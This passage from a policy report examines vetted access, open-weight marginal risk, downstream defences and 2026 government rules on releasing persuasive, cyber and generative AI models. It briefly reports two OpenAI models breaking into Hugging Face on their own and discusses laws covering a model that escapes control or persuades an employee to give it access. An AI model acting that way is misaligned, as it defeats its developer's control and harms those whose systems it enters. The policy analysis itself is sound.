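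Wybitul's argument that nobody need be worse off also fails for most persuasion, because chatbots already help with it and requiring verification would take away help that people now have. The argument does hold for the few subjects on which models now refuse, such as radicalisation. A psychologist may need realistic recruitment messages to test a programme against extremism. Her university's ethics board could vouch for the project, much as a biosafety committee would for a virologist's. Vetted researchers might also receive the persuasion transcripts that the UK AI Security Institute withholds. But this group is small, and it does not include the advertisers, campaigners and ordinary citizens who do most of the persuading.

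The case for giving defenders a head start is also weaker for persuasion. A security team can use a model to find and fix a flaw before attackers exploit it, but no similar fix would stop a misleading argument from working on the public. Early access makes more sense for fabricated recordings, since researchers could use it to build detectors, and a bank that heard a convincing voice clone might stop accepting voices as proof of identity.

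### Vetting activities instead of arguments

Companies could instead leave arguments alone and vet particular activities that make deception easier or spread it further.

| Activity | What a company could require | Lawful uses it might obstruct | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a real person's voice | Recorded consent from that person | Parody, and documentaries about people who have died | Clones made with another company's tool |
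| Running many accounts | A verified identity for each account, or disclosure of a common owner | Agencies that manage accounts for clients | Operators who borrow or steal identities |
| Automated posting above a set volume | The operator's name and a list of the accounts that will publish the text | Weather alerts, news services and charity appeals | Text that people copy and post by hand |
| Political targeting | Proof that the campaign is registered, and public copies of its messages | Small local groups with no staff to handle paperwork | Campaigns that hide their political purpose |

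Voice cloning is the best fit for vetted access, because one identifiable person can give or refuse permission, as the owner of a computer system can. OpenAI already requires a recording of the speaker's consent. This check depends more on the speaker's permission than on who the customer is, so a reputable film studio without an actor's permission should fail it, and an unknown student with a friend's permission should pass.

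Checks on bulk accounts would catch some careless operators. At Wybitul's price, identity checks would have cost the person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts less than $60, which is not much of a deterrent. Finding 29 people willing to lend their documents would have been harder. But an influence operation does not need many accounts with an AI company. The Malaysian service ran about a thousand fake accounts on social networks, and one AI account could have produced the posts for all of them. The social networks are better placed to notice the fake accounts.

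Automated posting raises a similar problem, because an AI company can see a customer generate 10,000 comments through its programming interface but can't see where they end up. It could ask customers above a certain volume to name the accounts that will publish the text, and suspend those who lie, but it would need information from the social networks to catch them. The advantage of a volume threshold is that it doesn't affect people who write a few letters or speeches, whatever their opinions.

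Political campaigns are easier to identify than persuaders in general, because many countries require them to register. OpenAI bans campaigning with its products, so a vetted exception would give campaigns more access than they have now. Restricting the use of personal data would do little to make their chatbots less persuasive, because personalisation added little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Making the messages public would be more useful, because journalists and opponents could then see whether a campaign was promising lower taxes to one group and higher spending to another.

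Companies are far from treating manipulation this way. For example, Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a long assessment of manipulation but lists only Fairwind under trusted access.

### Who would be left out, and who would decide

Vetting tends to favour large organisations. The companies in OpenAI's cyber programme include Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Nvidia, all of which have staff to handle applications and security rules, unlike a volunteer who maintains widely used software. AI developers have tried to make up for this. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*. OpenAI lets individuals verify themselves, and Flynn points out that any Google Cloud customer can use Google's repair tool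 with publicly available models.

In cybersecurity, it also makes sense to give large companies access first, because their repairs protect everyone who uses their software. This reason does not apply to persuasion, because a party that gets a better campaign tool does not share the benefit with its rivals. If only well-staffed campaigns could pass the checks, vetting would add to their existing advantage, so the checks would have to be simple enough for a candidate with two volunteers to pass.

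People outside the United States have often had to wait. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that only US businesses could apply at first, so the virologist in Senegal could not have applied, whatever her credentials. Wybitul suggests that companies work with regional authorities and approve people individually when their country has no equivalent certificate, and the NTI framework's flexible criteria have a similar purpose. These remedies can help with rules that companies set themselves, but companies cannot make exceptions to a government's export controls.

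In politics, companies would have a more understandable reason to treat foreigners differently, because covert foreign influence is one of the things they are trying to stop. But a check that relied on local authorities could make matters worse, because an authoritarian government would certify its own broadcaster and refuse to certify an exiled newspaper. A dissident might also be unwilling to give an identity document to any company that could lose it or have to hand it over.

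Vetting political users would also give private companies more power over speech. They would decide who could campaign with some of the most capable tools, and they would hold records linking names to political drafts. Wybitul recognises the risk of surveillance and leaks in biology, and recommends clear privacy policies and logging methods that protect individual users. The risk is greater in politics because thirty days of an opposition party's prompts could reveal its strategy. The company holding them may also care who wins, since the next government could regulate it.

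One reply is that companies already have this power. OpenAI's ban on campaigning is a private decision about political speech, and published criteria with an independent appeal would constrain such decisions more than the present arrangement does. A company could also limit its checks to voices, accounts and volume, so that it would need to know who was running a thousand accounts but not which candidate they supported. But it would still have to read some of the messages to distinguish a charity running a thousand accounts under its own name from a propagandist running a thousand that pretend to be concerned neighbours.

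## What does a restriction achieve once similar models can be downloaded?

Vetting works only on a model its developer still controls. Someone OpenAI turns away can look for an open-weight model that does the same job, and usually nobody checks who downloads it. A restriction therefore achieves more when the alternatives are poor and will stay poor for a long time.

### The marginal-risk argument

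*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that people who warn about open-weight models should show how much harm these models add beyond what already happens without them. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing how much open-weight models add to a harm. An analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, then estimates how much of the harm occurs without open-weight models, and describes existing defences. The analyst then presents the evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, estimates how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list and found six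 of them incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show added risk but did not call them wrong.

They also assessed two cases themselves. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images, because people could fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict one particular person and share it with others, who then needed little skill to use it. They reached this judgement even though Photoshop and simpler AI tools already existed, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

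People often use marginal risk to defend open release, but here it counted against open release. It still gives little support to withholding the next image generator, because the models behind these pictures run on a phone or a laptop and many people already have copies. Kapoor and colleagues thought it unrealistic to stop the models from spreading, and preferred to act against versions made for sexual images and against distribution of the pictures.

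Their judgement about software flaws is now out of date, which shows why estimates of marginal risk need repeating as models improve. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had used an open-weight model to automate the search for software flaws. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

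### Why small increases add up

If each new open-weight model raises the total risk by 5%, no single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the risk is 63% higher. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this problem and recommends that companies or regulators first set the amount of risk they will tolerate, then measure each increase against it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but calls it a "slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on a comparison with the previous release.

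Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested the larger model on practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, one of the company's best closed models at the time. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, so gpt-oss seemed to add little. But each developer could have used the others' models to argue that its own release added little, and together they had made models freely available that scored close to OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

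This objection does not refute the marginal-risk argument, which concerns how much risk one release adds. A fixed limit is used to judge whether the total risk is acceptable. A developer may correctly find that its model adds almost nothing to a total that is already too high. Withholding the model would then achieve little unless other developers did the same.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. It says developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced team could get it to do through fine-tuning. It also recommends that they periodically review whether a series of individually acceptable releases has changed the overall risk.

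### How Google and OpenAI take rivals into account

Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, a fixed baseline that guards against gradual increases in risk. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology similarly concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. But both companies can also consider their rivals' current models when deciding what safeguards a release needs.

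Google DeepMind treats this comparison as one of several considerations and sets no separate conditions for it. The rule covers manipulation as well as weapons and cyber attacks.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

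The last condition stops OpenAI from simply matching the least careful company. But it requires little if that company has almost no safeguards. Protection then depends on OpenAI's judgement about overall risk, and it is easier to argue that another dangerous model would change little when anyone can already download one. The clause does not apply to persuasion, which OpenAI no longer tracks under the framework.

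These rules may change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between open-weight and closed models differs by the kind of model, and researchers do not always measure it in months.

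| Kind of model | Estimated gap | Date of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Language, general ability | 4 months, compared with 3 in October 2025 | May 2026 |
| Language, cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months; a separate estimate gives 6 to 7 | July and October 2026 |
| Video with sound, made from an image | Within the margin of error; the open-weight model came out 4 months later | About August 2026 |
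| Images | Voters would prefer the best closed model about 65% of the time | Mid-2026 |
| Voice cloning | About 10 months between an early public service and a downloadable model | 2023 |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which gives a general estimate of how far open-weight models trail the leading models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

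The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cyberattack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on a simulated attack on a company network. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April. A later test gives this warning some support. The Decoder reports that British and US government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks.

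Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranks image and video generators by asking people to choose between two outputs. In its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, the open-weight MiniMax H3 scored 1,184 and ByteDance's closed Seedance 2.0 scored 1,191. A seven-point difference means people would prefer the closed model about 51% of the time. The gap had closed suddenly. *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, the company's ranking of videos made from text, shows no open-weight model from before July 2026 within 250 points of MiniMax H3. A closed developer that had expected a long lead would have lost most of it because one competitor decided to release its model's weights.

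For still images, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* put OpenAI's GPT Image 2 at 1,339 and the best open-weight model at 1,230. OpenAI released two better image models in September. The figure for voices, the time between the launch of ElevenLabs' cloning service and Coqui's publication of XTTS-v2, is much rougher because it compares when people could first use each product, not when their quality became equal.

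The gap between downloadable models and the best closed model matters only if misuse requires the best model. An attacker breaking into a well-defended network may need the newest abilities, but a fraudster with a convincing voice clone does not, nor does an abuser satisfied with pictures from an old copy of Stable Diffusion. Persuasion is more like the fraudster's case, because a well-tuned small model can be nearly as persuasive as a much larger one.

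Safeguards in a downloadable model add little to what a restriction achieves, because users can remove them. AISI's testers reported that safeguards barely hindered their work on recent open-weight models. A skilled team can also publish an altered version for people who couldn't remove the safeguards themselves. The computing power and expertise needed to run the largest models are a more effective obstacle, but probably a temporary one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the best models within a year.

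### What a delay is worth

A simple formula brings these considerations together:

harm avoided = monthly harm from misuse × share of misusers with no substitute × months of delay

The monthly harm is the harm people would do each month with this model if the developer released it. The share with no substitute is the proportion of those people who could not do the same harm with another model or tool. The delay lasts until an equally capable model becomes freely available.

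If releasing a model would create a 1 in 100,000 chance each month of a biological attack that kills a million people, the expected harm is ten deaths a month. If half of the potential attackers have no substitute and the delay lasts six months, withholding the model avoids 10 × 0.5 × 6 = 30 expected deaths. This figure is an average. The delay would almost certainly prevent no attack, but there is a very small chance that it would save a million lives.

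Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, or about $246 million a month. Suppose that criminals using a new voice generator would cause losses equal to 2% of that monthly figure, about $5 million. Many similar generators already exist, so suppose also that only 2% of these criminals have no substitute. Delaying the new generator's release by six months would then prevent $5 million × 0.02 × 6 = $600,000 in losses.

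All the inputs except the scam losses are illustrative. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption while the other two stay the same.

| Assumption that changes | Biological attack: range | Expected deaths avoided | Voice fraud: range | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly harm | 1 to 100 expected deaths | 3 to 300 | $2.5 million to $10 million | $300,000 to $1.2 million |
| Share with no substitute | 25% to 75% | 15 to 45 | 0.5% to 50% | $150,000 to $15 million |
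| Months of delay | 4 to 12 | 20 to 60 | 4 to 12 | $400,000 to $1.2 million |

The biological result depends most on the chance of an attack, which is so uncertain that a hundredfold range is not excessive. People who agree on the length of the delay and the available substitutes can still disagree about whether withholding the model is worthwhile.

For voice fraud, the effect of a restriction depends most on the share of criminals who have no substitute for the restricted generator. Existing losses put a rough limit on the monthly harm, but this share could be almost anything, depending on whether the new generator does something the old ones can't. Nearly every criminal has a substitute if it only sounds slightly better, but many may have none if it is the first to imitate a relative convincingly throughout a live video call.

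As the marginal-risk argument holds, substitutes can also determine how much a restriction on a biological design tool achieves. If an equally capable model can already be downloaded, the share of would-be attackers with no substitute falls towards zero, and so does the harm the restriction prevents, however deadly an attack would be.

The formula leaves out the harm that the delay does to legitimate users, such as patients who could have used the voice generator to speak. It also treats every misuser as equally dangerous. In biology this could be a serious error, because the most competent attackers are also the most likely to find a substitute.

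### Stopping harm after someone has used a model

Society can also stop harm at a later point, whichever model the attacker used.

| Defence | Who applies it | Does it work on output from any model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Companies that make DNA | Mostly | Suppliers that do not screen, and unfamiliar sequences |
| Marks on AI-generated content | Developers of generators | No | People who run their own copies can leave out the marks |
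| Signatures on genuine recordings | Camera makers and news organisations | Yes | Most genuine recordings have no signature |
| Detection software | Social networks, newsrooms and banks | Partly | Fakes unlike those it learned from |
| Removal of harmful posts | Social networks | Yes | Private channels, and views before removal |
| Checks on payments | Banks | Yes | Customers who insist on paying |

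A person who designs a toxin or a virus on a computer usually still has to order DNA. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer. A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2025 tested four programs used to screen sequences. The researchers used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins in tens of thousands of ways, without physically making any of them. Some of the programs missed many of the redesigned versions. After improvements, the programs flagged an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work.

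This result shows that defenders can repair screening without knowing which model an attacker will use. But a 3% gap is significant when AI can produce so many variants, and the repair works only at companies that use the improved software. For this reason, Concordia AI and Z.ai list mandatory screening among the measures that make society more resilient.

Provenance marking attaches information about origin to a recording, as a watermark or signed data. Concordia AI and Z.ai, who have an interest in open release, concede that marking AI content cannot be enforced for open-weight models. Marks from closed generators are fragile too. Sora's watermark, for example, could be removed. Signed data helps only if platforms display it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video containing such data to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial.

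Signing genuine recordings does not require cooperation from the people who build or run generators. It could help a news organisation prove that its footage is real. However, most genuine videos will probably remain unsigned for years, so viewers cannot assume that an unsigned video is fake.

Detection software is designed to recognise fakes that carry no mark. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard performance measure, openly available detectors scored 45% lower than on older benchmarks for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts. Detectors can still help a newsroom decide which videos to examine, but they are too unreliable to delete posts automatically.

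Social networks can remove a harmful recording no matter which generator produced it. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Stop NCII, a non-profit that coordinates the removal of known intimate images across several platforms. Removal is less effective against images that spread through encrypted messages.

Banks have a more reliable point of control because a fraudster usually needs a payment. A bank can hold an unusual transfer or call the customer back on a known number. Neither measure requires anyone to identify a fake voice, so both also work against a human impersonator. Fraud statistics rarely separate cloned voices from other methods, so they do not show how many voice-cloning frauds these checks prevent.

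In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, their advice to the British government, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recommend defensive measures against the risks of biological design tools, but say that AI-generated misinformation first needs more technical work. This difference is reasonable because DNA suppliers are a small group of companies that handle a physical product, while anyone with a social media account can publish a false video.

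Persuasion has no step that can be screened the way a DNA order or a bank transfer can. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it argued that many of the challenges needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level" and pointed to its support for provenance standards and state laws on the origin of content. These measures address fabricated content but not a chatbot that openly gives voters only one side of an issue.

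### What the extra time is for

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restrictions become less practical as more developers can build the same thing, and that they block good uses along with bad ones. It concludes that society should also reduce the harm an ability causes once it has spread. It groups the possible measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For voice fraud, criminal penalties might discourage an attempt, holding the payment could defeat it, and a refund would repair some of the loss. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of fraudulent transfers, up to £85,000, which also gives the banks a reason to stop the payments.

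Adaptation could partly answer the objection about small increases. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* points out that better defences can keep marginal risk low even while models improve. Concordia AI and Z.ai go further and would let the acceptable level of ability depend on how resilient the receiving society is. This is difficult to apply to published weights, because people in every country can download them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the management of open-weight models an area of mutual interest, partly for this reason.

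Whether anyone uses a delay to prepare can matter as much as its length. Suppose a new kind of impersonation would cost bank customers $5 million a month, criminals have no substitute for it, and banks need six months to install a check that halves the losses. With immediate release, customers lose $30 million in the first six months and $15 million in the next six, or $45 million in total. If the developer delays release by six months but the banks start work only at release, customers lose $30 million over the same year. If the banks start when the delay begins, customers lose $15 million. The formula gives a saving of $30 million, but the delay saves only $15 million if the banks don't use it to prepare.

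Developers have used this time most deliberately in cybersecurity. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window". Z.ai created a short window for an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, by giving it to vetted security partners first, then opening access more widely, and publishing the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

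Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox shows that finding and fixing flaws during this time is not enough. A published fix can show an attacker where the flaw was, so software makers also have to deliver updates to users much faster. In biology, the equivalent task is to get improved screening software to every DNA supplier. Withholding a model does not by itself accomplish either task.

For fabricated content, organisations that the developer does not control have to do most of the work, as OpenAI found with Voice Engine. Four to seven months may be enough for a bank to stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but probably not for a new law or an investigation. Ofcom's investigation of Grok had not produced a provisional finding after nine months.

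Relying on adaptation also shifts the burden from developers to other people. Banks have to pay for extra checks, and parents have to learn to doubt a call from their own child. A developer that cites society's defences as a reason to release a model could reasonably help pay for them, or at least tell the people responsible for those defences what is coming and when.

Delaying the release of a persuasive model would be easiest to justify if the delay lasted past an election. Even three months could then matter, but only if campaigns and propagandists had no comparable model in the meantime, and they already have several that are persuasive enough.

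## What do governments require of a release?

Most governments let developers decide whether to release a model. The European Union, California and New York require the largest developers to assess certain dangers and report on them, but none requires a developer to wait for permission. Rules on fabricated content mostly apply after release, to what a model produces or what people publish. In June 2026, the United States federal government departed from this pattern by restricting who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

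The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies | Does it reach persuasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Before release and during use | Yes, by name |
| EU ban on manipulative systems | AI systems that manipulate people and cause significant harm | At release and during use | Yes, if the harm is serious enough |
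| EU labelling duties | Chatbots and AI-generated content | At release and on publication | Only by requiring disclosure |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Mass casualties and very large financial losses | Before release and after incidents | Almost never |
| US executive order of June 2026 | National security risks of the most advanced models | Up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | Officials have focused on cyberattacks |
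| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images, real or fabricated | After publication | No |
| EU ban on sexual-image tools | AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent | At release and during use | No |
| China's rules on generative AI | Services that could influence public opinion, and AI-generated content | Before release and on publication | Yes, through state review |

### Harmful manipulation in the EU code

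The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to comply, and those that do not sign it must satisfy the Act by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

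Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; people losing control of a model; and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition lists persuasion separately from deception, so it is unclear whether a chatbot that sways millions of voters with accurate but one-sided arguments would be covered.

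For each of the four risks, a developer must define measurable levels based on what its models can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. It then tests the model, allows a margin for error and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The code's example safeguards include admitting only vetted users, widening access gradually and not publishing the weights at first. Before release, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials don't have to rely only on the developer's summary.

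OpenAI signed the code a few months after it stopped grading persuasion, so in Europe it has to set levels for a danger that its own framework no longer tracks. Unlike OpenAI's framework, the code doesn't require a risk to develop quickly or be hard to reverse, though either gives the risk more weight. The number of people who use a model is also a factor, which partly answers the objection that Google's manipulation test ignores reach.

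The code leaves developers to choose the levels, which is much easier for cyberattacks than for manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sets one cyber level at the point where a model can solve problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and succeed half the time. A developer whose model reached that level would have to check users' identities before giving them access to the model's advanced attack abilities. Persuasion has no comparable measure, because a shift of opinion in a paid experiment does not translate into a known effect on an election.

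The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a network of organisations that support democracy, argues that the manipulation category is too abstract to act on. It wants the code to name specific threats to elections, such as using AI to discourage people from voting. That would give developers something definite to test, though they could end up testing only the threats listed.

The code makes some allowance for marginal risk. A developer need not protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already available to download. It can also skip outside testing if quick benchmarks and any known differences suggest that its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. Like Google's checks on new versions, this comparison could miss an update that mainly made a model more persuasive.

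Biological design tools mostly fall outside the code, because a model that handles only proteins or genomes is not a general-purpose model. Most voice generators fall outside it for the same reason. The code therefore covers a chatbot that explains how to grow a virus, but not most of the openly available tools that RAND rated "Red".

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI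 and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports.

These powers still depend heavily on what companies disclose. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, Gao (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained about how the EU learned that two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face on their own. It found out from a company blog post. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses as well as public releases. The EU code applies to a developer's own use of a model, but officials cannot easily see that use.

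### The EU's ban on manipulative systems

The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright, whatever the size of the model. Since 2 February 2025, nobody in the EU may sell or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- it seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision;
- it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
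- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate provision covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty.

This law can apply even when people know they are being manipulated. The Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist. An artificial companion that used a lonely user's affection to take their savings could meet all four conditions. A campaign chatbot that openly argued for lower taxes would probably meet none of them, and the Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion.

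Harder cases lie between these two. A chatbot might frighten people away from voting with false stories about violence at polling stations. This would clearly be deceptive, but a court would have to decide whether being deterred from voting significantly harms each person or only the public as a whole. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, authorities have to assess each case individually. The ban therefore works mainly as a threat of punishment afterwards, and gives a developer little help in deciding before release whether a general-purpose chatbot is too persuasive.

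### Whether persuasion could count as a catastrophe in California or New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but the law does not let the state block a release. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

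The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

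Persuasion could meet this definition in theory. The listed crimes include extortion and theft by false pretences, so a model that ran a fraud on its own could qualify if one scheme took more than $1 billion, about a third of what Americans reported losing to all impostor scams in 2024. A criminal who used the model to write scripts and chose the victims would be supervising it, so the same losses would not count. A model that persuaded an employee to give it access to other computers might also qualify, if it escaped control and the incident caused enough damage.

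Election manipulation would almost never qualify, because a stolen election is neither a death nor a loss of property. Many separate frauds would not qualify either, because the definition requires a single incident. The definition also excludes information publicly available in a similar form from sources other than AI models. This marginal-risk rule would exclude most of the arguments a political chatbot uses.

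New York's legislature used a broader definition when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The cause could be a weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. This covered many more crimes than California's list, but an election crime would still have had to meet one of those thresholds. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

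Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law and removed the ban on release. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but persuasion is about as unlikely to count as such an incident as it is in California. Both states define harm by its size and suddenness, much as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion.

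Neither law covers most biological design tools, which are too specialised and usually much too small. Britain has been slower to legislate. Ritchie and colleagues noted in 2025 that the government had not yet delivered a promised law on the most advanced models. They describe British policy as regulating how people use AI rather than how companies develop it.

### When the US government chose the customers

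In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for federal officials to examine the most advanced models for national security risks before their public release. The review could last up to 30 days. Developers could choose whether to take part, and officials had not finished designing the process when the government began to intervene in particular releases.

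O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that, days after Anthropic unveiled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the administration issued a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. To comply, Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. There were about 20 of these customers, and OpenAI did not name them.

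The government's main concern was cyberattacks. After Anthropic warned about Mythos in April, officials feared that hackers could use such a model to attack critical computer networks. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, saw some truth in the warning but also blamed Anthropic's chief executive for alarming people. OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It accepted that the model could pose unforeseen risks, particularly when combined with other tools.

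Critics objected to both the evidence and the procedure. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an Amazon analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, the restriction did little to limit attackers and mainly hurt the company's customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with no law, process or oversight.

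Stamos's objection applies better to Fable than to Mythos, the stronger model. The government also treated the two differently. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. This makes more sense if officials were considering who would use the models than if they were ranking them by danger. Officials could examine the few organisations that received Mythos, but Anthropic wanted to offer Fable to everyone.

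The restrictions ended in stages. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", and Anthropic continued to negotiate over Fable. The public can now use Fable's successor, Fable 5.2, while Mythos remains available only through Anthropic's programmes for vetted users. OpenAI called its limit on Sol temporary and expected to widen access within weeks. It also said that government approval of customers should not become the "long-term default".

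Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to submit models for review before release. The June order sets out a voluntary review, but the directive to Anthropic showed that the administration was prepared to act without a company's agreement. A developer therefore cannot tell from the order alone what would lead the government to intervene, or how to appeal.

Officials could argue that a highly persuasive model also threatens national security, since a foreign government might use it to influence an election. They would then have to decide which companies, campaigns and newspapers could have access to it. An administration with a stake in the next election would be a poor judge of who should have access, even if it had good evidence that the model was dangerous.

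### Labels on AI-generated content

Governments have gone further in regulating fabricated content, and most of their rules require disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity to disclose that it is one. As Gao explains, publishers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, so an operation with a real editor could avoid this requirement.

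The EU requires developers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, audio, images and video. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the requirement applies from 2 August 2026 to systems that reach the market on or after that date, and from 2 December to older ones. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine for missing marks at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code on labelling.

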